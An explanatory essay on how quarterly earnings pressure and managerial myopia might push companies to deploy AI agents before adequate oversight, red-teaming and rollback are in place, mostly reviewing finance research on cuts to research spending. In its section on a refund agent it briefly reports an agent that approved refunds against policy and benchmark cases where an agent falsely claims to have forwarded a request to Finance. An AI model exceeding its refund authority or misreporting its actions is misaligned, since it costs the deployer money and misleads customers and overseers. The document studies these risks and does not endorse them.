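# Quarterly Earnings Pressure and the Premature Deployment of AI Agents

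## What are earnings pressure and managerial myopia, and what would it mean to deploy an AI agent too early?

Earnings pressure is the incentive for a company's managers to report profit at or above a near-term target. It can lead to managerial myopia, in which managers give up long-run value to reach that target. Finance and accounting researchers have studied both for more than three decades, mostly by looking at cuts to research budgets. The same pressure could affect how companies deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions in software or the world, with limited human direction. Like research, the people and tests that keep an agent safe cost money now and bring benefits later, if at all, so some managers could deploy agents before they are ready.

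### Profit targets and the one-cent miss

A listed company is one whose shares trade on a stock exchange. In the United States, listed companies have long published their results every three months. The headline figure is earnings per share, the profit for the period divided by the number of shares. Before the results come out, analysts at banks and research firms publish forecasts of that figure, and the mean or median of these forecasts is called the analyst consensus.

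A hypothetical retailer has 100 million shares, and analysts expect it to earn 51 cents a share this quarter. Two weeks before the quarter ends, the finance chief sees that profit will be $50 million, or 50 cents a share. A late shipment could have caused the $1 million shortfall, which is about 2% of profit. But investors know that managers have some room to shift profit between periods. If a company still misses by a cent, investors may conclude that it had already used up that room and that business is worse than it looks from the reported profit, and the share price can fall by much more than 2%.

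Misses of this size are common. Tong and Zhang (2024), in *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?*, examined US companies whose annual profit, measured before tax and research spending, had fallen slightly. Among those that kept up their research spending and reported lower profit than the year before, the median company fell one cent short of the consensus. The previous year's profit is also a target that matters. Tong and Zhang built their test around it, partly because analysts can revise their forecasts from month to month, which makes it hard for managers to plan a research cut around those forecasts.

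The finance chief has two ways to add the missing $1 million to reported profit (leaving tax aside). Accrual earnings management changes accounting estimates but not operations. If the retailer has set aside $5 million for business customers who will not pay their bills, lowering that estimate to $4 million raises reported profit by $1 million. Real earnings management changes what the company does. The retailer could postpone $1 million of staff training until next quarter, which raises profit by the same amount but leaves the staff untrained. Training is a discretionary expense, meaning that managers can cut it at once and accountants deduct it from current profit. Safeguarding an AI agent is also something a company does, so real earnings management is the form that matters here.

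### When is a cut myopic?

Cutting costs to reach a target is not always a mistake. Tong and Zhang consider it myopic only when it meets three requirements. Managers must underinvest in projects that create long-term value, they must do so to meet a short-term goal, and the underinvestment must impair the company's long-run growth and value.

Some apparent cuts are not underinvestment. Tong and Zhang criticize an earlier measure of myopia that relied partly on whether a company's research spending had grown by less than the median for all companies that year. If the median company raised its research budget by 10%, a company that raised its own by 8% could count as myopic. Other cuts are made for reasons unrelated to the earnings target. If the retailer closes a research project because the prototype failed, this may lift profit over the target, but the managers would have made the same choice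 in any quarter. And a cut with a short-term motive can still leave the company better off if the money was going to projects that would never have been profitable. Consistent with this, Tong and Zhang found that share prices reacted less negatively to research cuts at companies that had been overinvesting.

Some of the requirements are easier for an outsider to check than others. A fall in research spending appears in the accounts, but researchers have to infer the motive from circumstances, and the damage may take years to show.

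### An agent that can issue refunds

Suppose the retailer now hands customer service to an AI agent. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy, refunds the customer through the payment system and writes a reply. A chatbot that only explained the policy would not be an agent in this sense, because a member of staff would still have to issue the refund.

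The developer is the company that built the AI model or the agent. The deployer is the company that uses it in its own business or products, in this case the retailer. Either may face earnings pressure, but the retailer decides how much money the agent may pay out and who checks the payments.

Oversight means the people and tools that review, monitor and can stop what an agent does. At the retailer, it might consist of a clerk who approves refunds above $100, an alarm that sounds when the daily total jumps, and a switch that cuts the agent off from the payment system. Oversight also has to cover what the agent says. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a set of tests for business agents, includes a case in which the agent may offer a small goodwill credit but needs approval from the finance department for a larger refund. The customer demands far more than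 the limit, and no approval exists. The agent fails if it promises the refund or falsely claims to have passed the request to Finance. An alarm on payments would miss the false claim because no money moves. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which tests agents at simulated airline and retail service desks, audits what the agent did separately from what it said about the company's policy.

Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that the company can fix the faults. The retailer's testers would pose as customers and lie. In one case in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, a customer lies on the support ticket, writing that an employee has promised a discount and a full refund. In another, the deployer instructs the agent never to say that a refund was denied, and to say that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there.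 A red team that tried only customers' tricks would miss this fault.

Rollback capacity is the ability to withdraw an agent, reverse its actions and return to the earlier way of working. The retailer needs a record of every refund, a way to recover the wrong ones, and enough trained staff to answer customers by hand. The staff may be the easiest part to lose. If the retailer has already dismissed its service team to book the savings, it can switch the agent off but will have no trained staff to take over.

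Suja Viswesan, a cybersecurity executive at IBM, described one such failure, according to the Korean technology news site Digital Today. In Viswesan's account, a customer-service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. In the same article, Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft warns that autonomous systems sometimes fail at scale, with small errors piling up before anyone notices.

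### How many companies run agents, and how freely

Estimates of use depend on what counts as using an agent. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG reported in September 2026 that 62% of the organizations it surveyed were deploying agents, up from 53% a quarter earlier. The same publication elsewhere describes the 62% as building, testing or deploying them, which is a looser standard. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy McKinsey instead asked whether organizations were "scaling" agents in at least one business function. In *The state of AI in 2026*, they report that 40% of respondents from organizations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue said yes, compared with 22% at smaller ones.

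Far fewer companies let agents act entirely alone. In a 2026 survey of 951 companies, Bain & Company found that 7% had fully autonomous agents in live use. The largest group, 38%, required human approval. Another 32% let the agent work within set limits and brought in a person for exceptions.

Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports a much higher figure. More than half of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies said their teams' AI could act within defined rules without routine review, or could finish whole processes without human approval. The survey, by the research firm Vanson Bourne, covered five kinds of AI, including predictive analytics and older process automation. It also counted systems that act freely within fixed rules, which Bain would probably place in its middle group. A retailer whose agent pays refunds of up to $100 unchecked would count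 in the higher figure but not in Bain's 7%. Bain's two less supervised groups add up to 39%, which narrows the gap. The rest may arise because the respondents were managers describing what they believed their teams were running.

Companies appear to have been adding human checks as agents spread. KPMG's *The ROI Horizon* (2026) reports that 63% of organizations require human validation of agent outputs, up from 22% a year earlier. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval of changes to live systems rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. In August, 32% of these respondents already allowed some low-risk changes without approval. The August survey had only 140 respondents, who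 chose to take part, so the size of the increase is somewhat uncertain.

A requirement for human validation can also be fairly light. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) of 204 US business leaders, the most popular way to limit the risks of agents, at 52%, was to have a person validate the outputs without overseeing each action. For the refund agent, someone would check the outcome of a case but not each step the agent took.

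### Too early for whom?

Premature deployment means putting an agent into use earlier, or with fewer safeguards, than the firm would choose if no near-term target were at stake. The benchmark is the firm's own long-run interest. The best choice for society can differ, because some of the costs and benefits fall on people outside the firm (externalities).

Suppose that launching the refund agent this quarter would save the retailer $1 million, the amount it needs to reach 51 cents a share. Waiting a quarter would allow time for red-teaming but give up the saving. The table shows three invented cases, in millions of dollars. The later cost is the extra expense of repairing the agent's mistakes if the retailer launches this quarter.

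| Case | Saving from launching now | Later cost to the retailer | Effect on customers | Best for the retailer | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | Wait | Wait |
| B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 loss | Launch | Wait |
| C | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 gain | Wait | Launch |

In case A, a manager who launches to reach the target gives up $1.5 million later for $1 million now. This is premature deployment, and it meets all of Tong and Zhang's requirements for myopia. In case B, the retailer gains $0.4 million by launching, but its customers lose $0.7 million in time and trouble. Earnings pressure does not explain this launch, because a patient, family-owned company with no outside shareholders would launch too. Making the retailer pay for its customers' losses would change its decision. In case C, customers gain from quicker answers that the retailer cannot charge for, so a manager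 who hurries harms the firm but benefits everyone else by more.

Real companies don't have figures this neat, and red-teaming is partly a way to estimate the later cost. Whether a launch was premature therefore depends on what the firm could reasonably have expected at the time, not on how the launch turned out.

### The claim as a chain

The claim that earnings pressure leads companies to deploy agents too early has four links:

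1. A profit target is at risk.
2. Managers respond by cutting spending or by hurrying a project that promises savings.
3. The cut or the hurry falls on the safeguards of an AI agent.
4. Harm becomes likelier.

All four links have to hold, and their probabilities multiply. If a third of threatened companies cut something, and one in ten of those cuts involved an agent's safeguards, only about one threatened company in thirty would be affected.

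Published accounts and analysts' forecasts show when a company risks missing an earnings target. Tong and Zhang collected 2,578 cases, each covering one company in one year between 1996 and 2017, in which profit before deducting tax and research spending had fallen by an amount the company could offset by cutting research spending by 20% or less.

Researchers study how managers respond by comparing what such companies did next. In 825 of Tong and Zhang's cases, managers cut research and matched the previous year's profit, and in 1,753 they did not cut and fell short. Tong and Zhang left out companies that cut and still fell short, so the split is not a true rate of cutting, but it shows that many managers accept a miss. They also concede that they cannot rule out every other difference between the two groups. Investors marked down the shares of the companies that cut. Tong and Zhang cite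 a 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal in which most executives said they would pass up a worthwhile project rather than miss a short-term target. There is less evidence on whether pressure makes managers hurry projects. In KPMG's survey of 204 leaders, 76% named pressure to demonstrate value to investors or the board as an influence on their AI strategy, but such pressure need not involve quarterly results.

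The claim that companies under earnings pressure cut their agents' safeguards rests mainly on an analogy with cuts to research. Like research, red-teaming and human review are generally treated as current expenses under accounting rules, and outsiders can hardly see them. Companies do not normally report what they spend on these safeguards, so nobody can yet run Tong and Zhang's comparison on them. The surveys of human approval describe how companies supervise their agents, but they don't show whether profit targets had any influence. The rise in human validation that KPMG reports counts against the claim, since a company short of money may protect these checks and cut elsewhere.

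Incident reports and experiments are needed to determine whether weaker safeguards make harm more likely. Plumb reports that 61% of respondents whose organizations test AI before release had, in the past year, seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that reached customers. Testing evidently misses a lot, though the figure cannot show how much worse things would be with less testing.

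In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of review in a simulated shop where an agent handles customers' orders. Each time the agent proposed an action in the shop's software, such as cancelling an order, the researchers randomly assigned it, with even odds, to be reviewed or to take effect directly. They then recorded whether the agent went on to complete the task. Because the assignment was random, a difference in success reflects the review and not the difficulty of the case. Review raised the success rate for several groups of order-handling actions, but the reviewer was an AI model, so the result may not carry over to human clerks. In a second test environment, the effect varied with the agent and the kind of task, and review may have lowered the success rate for some actions. It would not be myopic for a company to drop only the reviews that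 do no good, because it would save money without raising the risk of harm.

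## Why would a rational manager give up long-run value to reach a quarterly number?

The claim that earnings pressure leads to premature deployment assumes that managers cut worthwhile spending when a profit target is at risk. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that even managers who care about the share price can do this when investors cannot see the cut. Many economists used to doubt it because, if investors value companies correctly, a cut that harms long-run value should lower the share price, so these managers should avoid it. The financial economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers act short-sightedly only when they care too little about share prices or misunderstand what moves them.

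### Investors who are not fooled

In Stein's model, a company's profit has a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a temporary part, such as the effect of a late shipment. Nobody can observe the two separately, so investors estimate future profit from reported profit. A higher profit today raises their estimate and therefore the share price.

Managers can add to today's profit by "borrowing" from the next period, for example by putting off a worthwhile investment. They give up the least valuable projects first, so each dollar of borrowing does more damage than the last. Investors see total profit but not how much of it is borrowed. Managers care about today's share price because they will sell some of their shares at that price. Stein notes that a takeover threat, a need to issue new shares, or pay linked to the share price would have the same effect.

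A simplified version shows how this works. The manager puts weight *a* on today's share price and 1 − *a* on long-run value. Each dollar of unexpected profit raises the company's market value by *k* dollars. Borrowing *b* destroys (*g*/2)*b*² of long-run value. One more dollar of borrowing is then worth *ak* to the manager and costs the manager (1 − *a*)*gb*. The manager stops where the two are equal:

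*b* = *ak* / ((1 − *a*)*g*)

If *a* = 0.2, *k* = 4 and *g* = 0.5 for the retailer from the previous section, with amounts in millions of dollars, then *b* is 2. The retailer raises this quarter's profit by $2 million, perhaps by postponing staff training, and loses $1 million of long-run value.

Investors can do this calculation too, so they expect $2 million of borrowing and subtract it from reported profit. As a result, the borrowing does not raise the share price. The table shows why the manager borrows anyway. The manager's payoff is 0.2 times the change in market value minus 0.8 times the long-run loss, where the change in market value includes only the response to unexpected profit.

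| Borrowing investors expect | Actual borrowing | Change in market value | Long-run loss | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | +8 | 1 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | −8 | 0 | −1.6 |

If investors expected no borrowing, the manager could gain by surprising them, so they have no reason to assume there will be none. Once they expect $2 million of borrowing, a manager who refuses to borrow reports $2 million less than they expected. They take this as bad news about the business, and the company's market value falls by $8 million. So the manager borrows and ends up worse off than if nobody had borrowed or expected it. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

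With *a* = 0.1, borrowing falls to $0.89 million and the loss to about $0.20 million. Halving the weight on today's price removes about four-fifths of the loss because the loss is assumed to grow with the square of the borrowing. A different assumption would change the exact fraction.

In Stein's more general model, the company borrows again in every period, and the damage can follow any curve on which each extra dollar borrowed costs more than the last. The value of *k* depends on what investors learn from current profit. If an extra dollar of profit today leads them to expect 30 cents more in every future period, and they discount the future at 10% a period, the extra future profits are worth $3. Adding the original dollar, which the company pays out as a dividend, makes *k* equal to 4. When the damage is quadratic, as it is here, Stein's equation reduces to the formula above.

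Stein's model explains why a rational manager might cut too much, but its numbers should not be taken as estimates of how much real managers cut. With *a* = 0.2, the manager would reject any project that returned less than 120% by the next period. Even *a* = 0.1 gives a hurdle of 59%, and few boards would tolerate either.

### Spending that investors cannot see

Stein's argument applies to spending that investors cannot separate from ordinary costs. Investors can easily identify a new factory, so managers gain little by forgoing one. Extra staff time for customers is also an investment, because it brings loyalty later, but the accounts record it as an operating expense. Research falls in between, because companies report it separately. Stein also expects more myopia at mature companies, where current profit is a good guide to the future, than at start-ups whose main product does not exist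 yet.

Stein describes the case of Analog Devices, a chipmaker that set up a subsidiary in 1980 to finance small technology firms. The firms' losses did not appear in Analog's reported profit until accounting standards changed in 1985. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's in-house research kept growing. The timing suggests that Analog cut the investments because they now reduced its reported profit, though a single case cannot establish this.

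Pressure from investors can also lead to too much investment. In *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment...?*, Bebchuk and Stole (1993) show that companies invest too little when investors cannot observe how much they invest, and too much when investors can observe the amount but not how productive it is.

Investors can see that a company has launched an AI agent, but they can hardly tell how useful it is or how many hours the company spent on red-teaming. A manager trying to impress them might therefore launch too many agents and safeguard them too little. This argument applies a general theory of investment to a case it was not written for, and competition between firms could also cause rushed launches, even without a profit target.

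### The manager's job and the penalty at the target

Besides lifting the share price, inflating profit can make a manager look more talented, because employers have to judge whether a good year reflects talent or luck. Employers learn to allow for inflated results, so a manager who holds back looks worse than the rest. Michigan Ross business school's page on the finance professor *M.P. Narayanan* summarizes a 1985 model of this kind, in which the preference for short-term results is stronger among less experienced managers and weaker when contracts are longer or the business is riskier. One likely reason is that a single result reveals more about a manager with a short record and less about one in a risky business.

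None of this explains why a one-cent miss should matter so much, because in Stein's model every dollar of profit counts equally, whether or not it carries the company over a target. Real managers seem to face an extra penalty for falling short. *CEO and CFO Career Consequences to Missing Quarterly Earnings Benchmarks* (Srinivasan, 2008) reports on a study of large US companies between 1993 and 2004. Chief executives whose companies missed the analyst consensus in two quarters of a year received a bonus lower by 14% of salary, and 24% less in shares and options. If the company missed in all four quarters, the bonus was lower by 28% of salary and the chance of dismissal rose by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 3%. The study controlled for profitability, share returns and the size of the surprise, but boards may have known of problems that these measures do not capture,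 so the misses may not have caused the whole penalty.

Even a small penalty for missing the target can change what a manager does. Suppose the retailer's manager owns 1% of the shares and has already borrowed the $2 million that investors expect, but profit is still $1 million short of the consensus. Borrowing another $1 million lowers the manager's payoff, measured at the scale of the whole company, from −$0.8 million to −$1.0 million. The manager's 1% share of that difference is $2,000. Any personal penalty above $2,000 makes the extra borrowing worthwhile for the manager, even though it raises the company's long-run loss from $1 million to $2.25 million.

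*Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1999) gives reasons why outsiders judge companies by thresholds. One is that many of their decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to make a loan or dismiss a chief executive. An earnings target can influence executives even if only some boards care about it. Suppose one board in four does, and would have a 40% chance of dismissing an executive who missed the target. An executive who does not know which kind of board is in charge then faces a 10% risk of dismissal for missing it, which may be enough to prompt a spending cut.

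A manager whose company is far below its target has the opposite incentive, according to the same paper. Because the bonus is already lost, it makes sense to bring costs forward so that fewer fall in the next year. The pressure to cut should therefore be greatest at companies only slightly short of their targets.

### Why boards might want the pressure

In Stein's model, earnings pressure harms the company's owners. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, proposes that boards tolerate it because profit targets keep managers from overspending. Managers enjoy research projects, which bring them prestige and a larger company to run, so they would spend more on research than the owners want. A penalty for missing analysts' forecasts counteracts this, because each dollar spent on research makes a miss more likely. In the simplest version of Terry's model, the board can set the penalty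 to exactly offset the manager's enjoyment, and research falls to the level that is best for the company.

Terry then built a model of the whole economy and fitted it to data on about 2,500 listed US companies from 2003 to 2018. The model had to reproduce several patterns, including the tendency of profits to land just above forecasts. In the fitted model, managers treat a dollar of research as if it cost about 91 cents, and profit targets raise that perceived cost by 2.4 cents on average. Boards do not use stronger penalties to offset the whole 9 cents because managers, who know more than analysts about where profit is heading, make opportunistic cuts that harm the company when they are close to the target.

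Terry estimates that removing the targets would lower the average company's value by 1.25% but benefit the economy. Annual growth would rise by 4.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) from 2%, and households would gain as much as if their consumption had risen by 1.1%. The two results differ because the social return to research, which includes everyone's benefit, is higher than the private return to the company. Later inventors build on the research, and companies cannot charge customers for everything a new product is worth to them.

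The size of these effects is uncertain. In Terry's alternative versions of the model, the gain in growth ranges from 1.8 to 6.0 basis points and the gain in welfare from about 0.4% to 1.5%. Whether managers really overspend on research matters more, because if they don't, the targets have nothing useful to correct. Terry inferred the overspending from the pattern of profits, forecasts and research spending, and did not observe it directly. Terry accepts that some of the pressure may come from capital markets, as Stein proposed.

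### Does the argument apply to safety spending?

Terry's argument has two parts, and they apply to AI safeguards to different degrees.

Safeguards often protect people outside the company, so their social return can exceed their private return, as it does for research. In case B of the previous section, launching the refund agent early gained the retailer $0.4 million but cost its customers $0.7 million. If a profit target led the manager to launch early, the owners would gain, but customers would lose more than the owners gained.

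The size of the gap depends on which failure a safeguard prevents. If the agent wrongly rejects refunds, customers bear most of the cost. If it pays refunds too freely, the retailer loses money and some customers gain. A limit on payouts therefore mainly protects the owners, who would not want a manager to remove it to reach a target.

The idea that targets restrain wasteful managers is harder to apply here. Few managers gain prestige from having clerks approve refunds. An AI developer's safety research might be an exception, since it can bring scientific recognition. Elsewhere, managers seem more likely to enjoy launching an agent than checking it. Owners might then want to restrain the launch, but a profit target is poorly suited to that because managers can meet it with any savings that arrive in time, including those from launching early and cutting safeguards.

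Terry's estimates for growth and welfare do not apply to safety. In the model, research raises growth because each invention makes later ones easier. Safeguards mainly prevent losses, so the harm from weakening them would need a separate estimate.

### Could a cut be good news?

*The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2022), a working paper revised in 2026, gives another reason why cutting investment might make sense, even when it looks myopic. Suppose a company's share price has fallen. The manager knows that the trouble is temporary, but investors do not, and they have little reason to take the manager's word for it. The manager can instead cut investment to report a higher profit, which investors take as a sign that the company is healthy.

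This works only if a struggling company finds it harder to do the same. In the model, such a company tends to earn less before investment and loses more from the same cut. Suppose the best amount to invest is $4 million for a healthy company and $1 million for a struggling one. Under the model's formula for returns, cutting $1 million costs the healthy company about $0.07 million, because it loses only its least valuable projects. The same cut costs the struggling company $1 million, because it eliminates all of its investment.

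Aghamolla and colleagues tested the idea using a 2003 scandal over illegal trading at 25 groups of US mutual funds. When customers withdrew their money, the funds had to sell shares in companies unconnected to the scandal. Companies in which these funds held larger stakes were about 25 percentage points more likely to cut research and either match the consensus or beat it by up to one cent, compared with a sample average of 11%. When such companies did this, their shares returned about 0.9% more in the three days around the announcement than the earnings surprise and other controls would predict. Their research spending was lower than that of comparable companies for two quarters but later recovered, as one would expect if the trouble was temporary.

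Tong and Zhang, by contrast, found that investors marked down companies that cut research to match the previous year's profit. Investors may react better when they have reason to think a setback is temporary, as they did after the fund scandal. Aghamolla and colleagues also found that companies that made these cuts had better share returns over the next two years than similar companies that missed their forecasts. This is weaker evidence, because companies that reach their targets may be healthier. Terry's model produces the same pattern, since stronger companies have larger research budgets to trim.

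In the model, cutting investment temporarily raises investors' estimate of the company's value, but it lowers the company's final value even when the signal works. Owners who sell soon benefit from the higher share price, while those who never sell only lose from the cut.

The argument is weaker still for safeguards that protect outsiders. A cut is a convincing signal partly because it hurts a struggling company more. If customers bear most of the damage from weak oversight, cutting oversight hurts a struggling company little more than a healthy one, so investors learn less from the higher profit.

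### Who would want to stop the cuts?

The theories differ on which spending managers cut and on whether the owners lose by it.

| Theory | Spending most likely to fall | Would owners want to stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inflating profit that investors already discount (Stein) | Investments that look like ordinary costs, in every period | Yes |
| Penalty at the target (Degeorge and colleagues) | Anything managers can cut or delay quickly, at companies slightly short of the target | Usually, unless the penalty also prevents waste |
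| Discipline by the board (Terry) | Research and other projects that managers enjoy, with deeper cuts near the target | No, apart from the opportunistic cuts near the target |
| Signalling (Aghamolla and colleagues) | Investment that a healthy company can cut cheaply and restore later, after a temporary setback | It depends on how soon they plan to sell |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Aghamolla and colleagues found that companies were more likely to use research cuts as a signal when their managers had stronger reasons to care about short-term stock prices.

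Stein's theory seems to fit AI agents best, because investors can rarely separate spending on red-teaming and human review from other operating costs. If weaker safeguards would harm the company itself, its owners have a reason to change how they pay and judge managers. But owners may prefer an early launch when the harm falls mainly on customers, and giving owners more influence over managers would not prevent it.

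## What do firms cut when they are about to miss a target?

Companies about to miss a profit target appear to cut research, advertising, maintenance and other discretionary expenses. Most finance executives in one survey said their company might do so, and research and overhead spending grows more slowly at companies that narrowly reach a target than at those that narrowly miss. This does not prove that the target caused the difference. Most of the evidence concerns annual targets, and some of the evidence on quarterly targets conflicts.

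### What executives said they would do

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of finance executives conducted in late 2003. The researchers emailed a questionnaire to 3,174 members of a professional organization, handed out a paper version at a conference in New York, and interviewed 20 more executives. About one in ten recipients answered the questionnaire, giving responses from 401 companies. Most of the published percentages are based on the 312 companies that the researchers could identify as publicly listed.

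Executives were asked what their company might do if, near the end of a quarter, profit looked likely to fall below the desired target. They could choose several answers. The most common, at 79.9%, was to cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55.3% agreed that they might delay a new project even if this meant a small sacrifice in value. Far fewer would change the accounting, with 27.9% saying they might draw on reserves set aside earlier and 7.9% that they might alter accounting assumptions. One executive explained that auditors can question a company's accounting but cannot easily challenge decisions made in the ordinary course of business.

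Another question described a project that would return 16% at a company whose cost of capital was 12%, so it was worth doing. Analysts expected the company to earn $1.90 a share, and the project would reduce that quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with the project | Average stated chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
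| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally valuable in every row, but the chance of going ahead drops by 21 percentage points when the project would make the firm miss a target it would otherwise hit. Below the target, the size of the shortfall makes little difference. Degeorge and colleagues' theory implies that managers far below a target should become more willing to take on costs, but only 12% of executives were more willing to start the project at $1.40 than at $1.80.

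The survey's best-known figure is that 78% of executives would give up some value for smoother profits: 52% would make a small sacrifice, 24% a moderate one and 2% a large one. The question did not define these sizes. Tong and Zhang cite the 78% as the share who would forgo a worthwhile project to avoid missing a target, but the question was about smoothing profits. On a separate question about a project that would cause a miss, only about a third of executives put the chance of going ahead below one half.

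Executives said they cared about targets mainly because of investors and their own reputations. Of those surveyed, 86.3% said meeting targets builds credibility with the capital market, and 77.4% said it helps management's external reputation. Only 40.1% said it helps employees earn bonuses. In interviews, executives explained that companies often set internal targets above the analyst consensus, so meeting the consensus does not guarantee a bonus. They worried more about their careers. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Graham and colleagues acknowledge that executives may be more willing to admit worrying about the share price than about their own pay.

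The answers are now 23 years old. Executives gave them soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when the Sarbanes–Oxley Act had just made them certify their companies' accounts. This may have made them warier of accounting tricks, or of admitting to them. The respondents' companies were also larger than the typical listed company. Above all, people do not always do what they say they might do. The figures may be too high if executives repeated what they learned in business school, or too low if they were reluctant to admit harming their company.

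Pressure to meet a target could delay the launch of an AI agent as well as hasten it. Some interviewed executives mentioned postponing or cancelling software spending to reach a target, and they could do the same with an agent that costs money to set up this quarter and saves money only later. The survey had no question about whether executives would hurry a project that saves money immediately, so it does not support the claim that earnings pressure speeds up such launches.

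### Detecting unusual cuts in company accounts

To find out what companies actually do, researchers need an estimate of what each company would have spent without the target. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings Management Through Real Activities Manipulation*, obtained one by comparing each company with others in its industry in the same year. The regression for discretionary expenses is:

*D*/*A* = α₀ + α₁(1/*A*) + β(*S*/*A*) + ε

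*D* is this year's spending on research, advertising and overhead, *A* is the company's total assets at the end of last year, and *S* is last year's sales. Dividing by assets makes large and small companies comparable. Roychowdhury used last year's sales because a company trying to raise its profit may also inflate this year's sales, for example by offering discounts. If the formula used this year's sales, the inflated figure would raise predicted spending and make normal spending look like a cut.

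The last term, ε, is the difference between actual and predicted spending as a share of assets. Suppose the retailer from the earlier sections has $1 billion in assets and the regression predicts discretionary spending of 20% of assets, or $200 million. If the retailer spends $190 million, ε is −0.01, and the method counts $10 million as an abnormal cut.

Roychowdhury then looked at companies that had reported a profit just above zero, since these were the most likely to have taken unusual steps to avoid a loss. Their discretionary spending was abnormally low. They also appeared to have offered discounts to bring sales forward and to have produced more goods than they needed. Overproduction spreads a factory's fixed costs over more units, which lowers the reported cost of the goods sold that year.

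The weakness of the method is that ε includes everything the regression leaves out. A retailer may spend less than its competitors because it is efficient, or because it sells basic goods that need little advertising. *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) describes a broader criticism by the accounting scholar Ray Ball, who argues that research of this kind implies implausibly large distortions, which auditors somehow miss although academics with much less information can find them.

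Bushee's *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior* (1998) examined only companies that could reverse a fall in profit by cutting research. According to Tong and Zhang's summary, managers were less likely to make such a cut when institutions, such as pension funds and mutual funds, owned much of the company. They were more likely to make it when the institutions traded in and out quickly and bought shares that had recently risen. This fits Stein's theory, in which managers cut more when they care more about the current share price. But short-term investors may prefer companies that were going to cut research anyway, so the pattern does not establish that the owners caused the cuts.

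### Companies that just meet the forecast

Terry compared US companies that just met analysts' forecasts with those that just missed, using annual data from 1990 to 2018. For the spending comparison, the target was the median forecast at the start of the financial year. Many companies report profits at or just above this figure and few narrowly miss it, which suggests that some adjust something to reach it.

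Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at companies that just met the forecast. Overhead, which includes advertising and administration, grew 3.5 points less. The estimated gap for spending on buildings and equipment was 2.0 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Accounting rules could explain this pattern. A company spreads the cost of a building over many years instead of deducting it at once, so postponing the building raises this year's profit only slightly. The contrast is less certain than it looks, though, because the margin of error for buildings and equipment allows for a gap of up to about 5 points, as large as the one for research.

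The cuts seem to be real, not just relabelled expenses. Over the next four years, patenting grew 23 percentage points less at the companies that just met the forecast. Patenting weighted by stock-market value and by citations from later patents also fell, but these two results are less certain.

Chief executives and finance chiefs benefited when their companies just met the forecast. Their total pay was 3.6% higher, and they were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave in the following year, against an average departure rate of 12.3%.

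Terry says that these differences are not causal effects of meeting a target. Comparing the two sides of a threshold can show cause and effect when chance decides who lands on which side, as it might for otherwise similar students who score 49 and 50 on an exam with a pass mark of 50. But companies partly choose their side. A company may meet the forecast because it cut research. Companies that just meet the forecast may also be stronger to begin with, as they are in Terry's model.

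The 4.4-point gap is also an average over companies that cut research on purpose and companies that did not. Terry's data contain about 18 narrow successes for every 10 narrow misses. If the two groups would otherwise have been equal, at 14 each, then 4 of the 18 successes moved up from below the target. If those four account for the whole gap, each one's research growth was about 20 points lower than it would have been. This rough estimate probably overstates the typical cut, because some companies will have met the target by other means, such as accounting estimates. But it suggests that a minority of companies may be making large cuts while most make none.

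### Buying back shares to reach the target

A company can also raise its earnings per share without earning more, by buying back shares. If the retailer had about 98 million shares instead of 100 million, its $50 million profit would be 51 cents a share instead of 50. At a hypothetical price of $30 a share, buying back those roughly 2 million shares would cost about $59 million. The full cost would be higher, because the retailer would lose interest on the cash and because earnings per share is calculated from the average number of shares over the period, so a late purchase counts only in part.

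Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2016), in *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases*, used buybacks that raise earnings per share to study spending cuts. For each quarter, they calculated what a company's earnings per share would have been without any buyback, then compared companies that would have just missed analysts' consensus forecast with companies that would have just met it. The first group was much more likely to make a buyback that raised earnings per share. Companies in that group also later reduced investment and employment relative to the second group, and held less cash.

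This comparison avoids part of the problem with Terry's because it groups companies by what their earnings per share would have been without a buyback, which the buyback itself cannot change. Other actions, such as a research cut earlier in the quarter, could still determine which group a company falls into. In Terry's case, lower research spending raises profit directly, whereas here the company seems to cut investment and jobs because it has spent the money on its own shares.

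In the survey by Graham and colleagues, only 12.4% of executives said their company might buy back shares to reach a target. Either executives understated what they would do, or a fairly small group of companies accounts for the effect.

### Do investors see through the cuts?

Managers would have less reason to make a harmful cut if investors always recognized it. Tong and Zhang found that investors penalized research cuts in the five days around the profit announcement, but only at companies with sophisticated investors, who are presumably better at working out where the extra profit came from.

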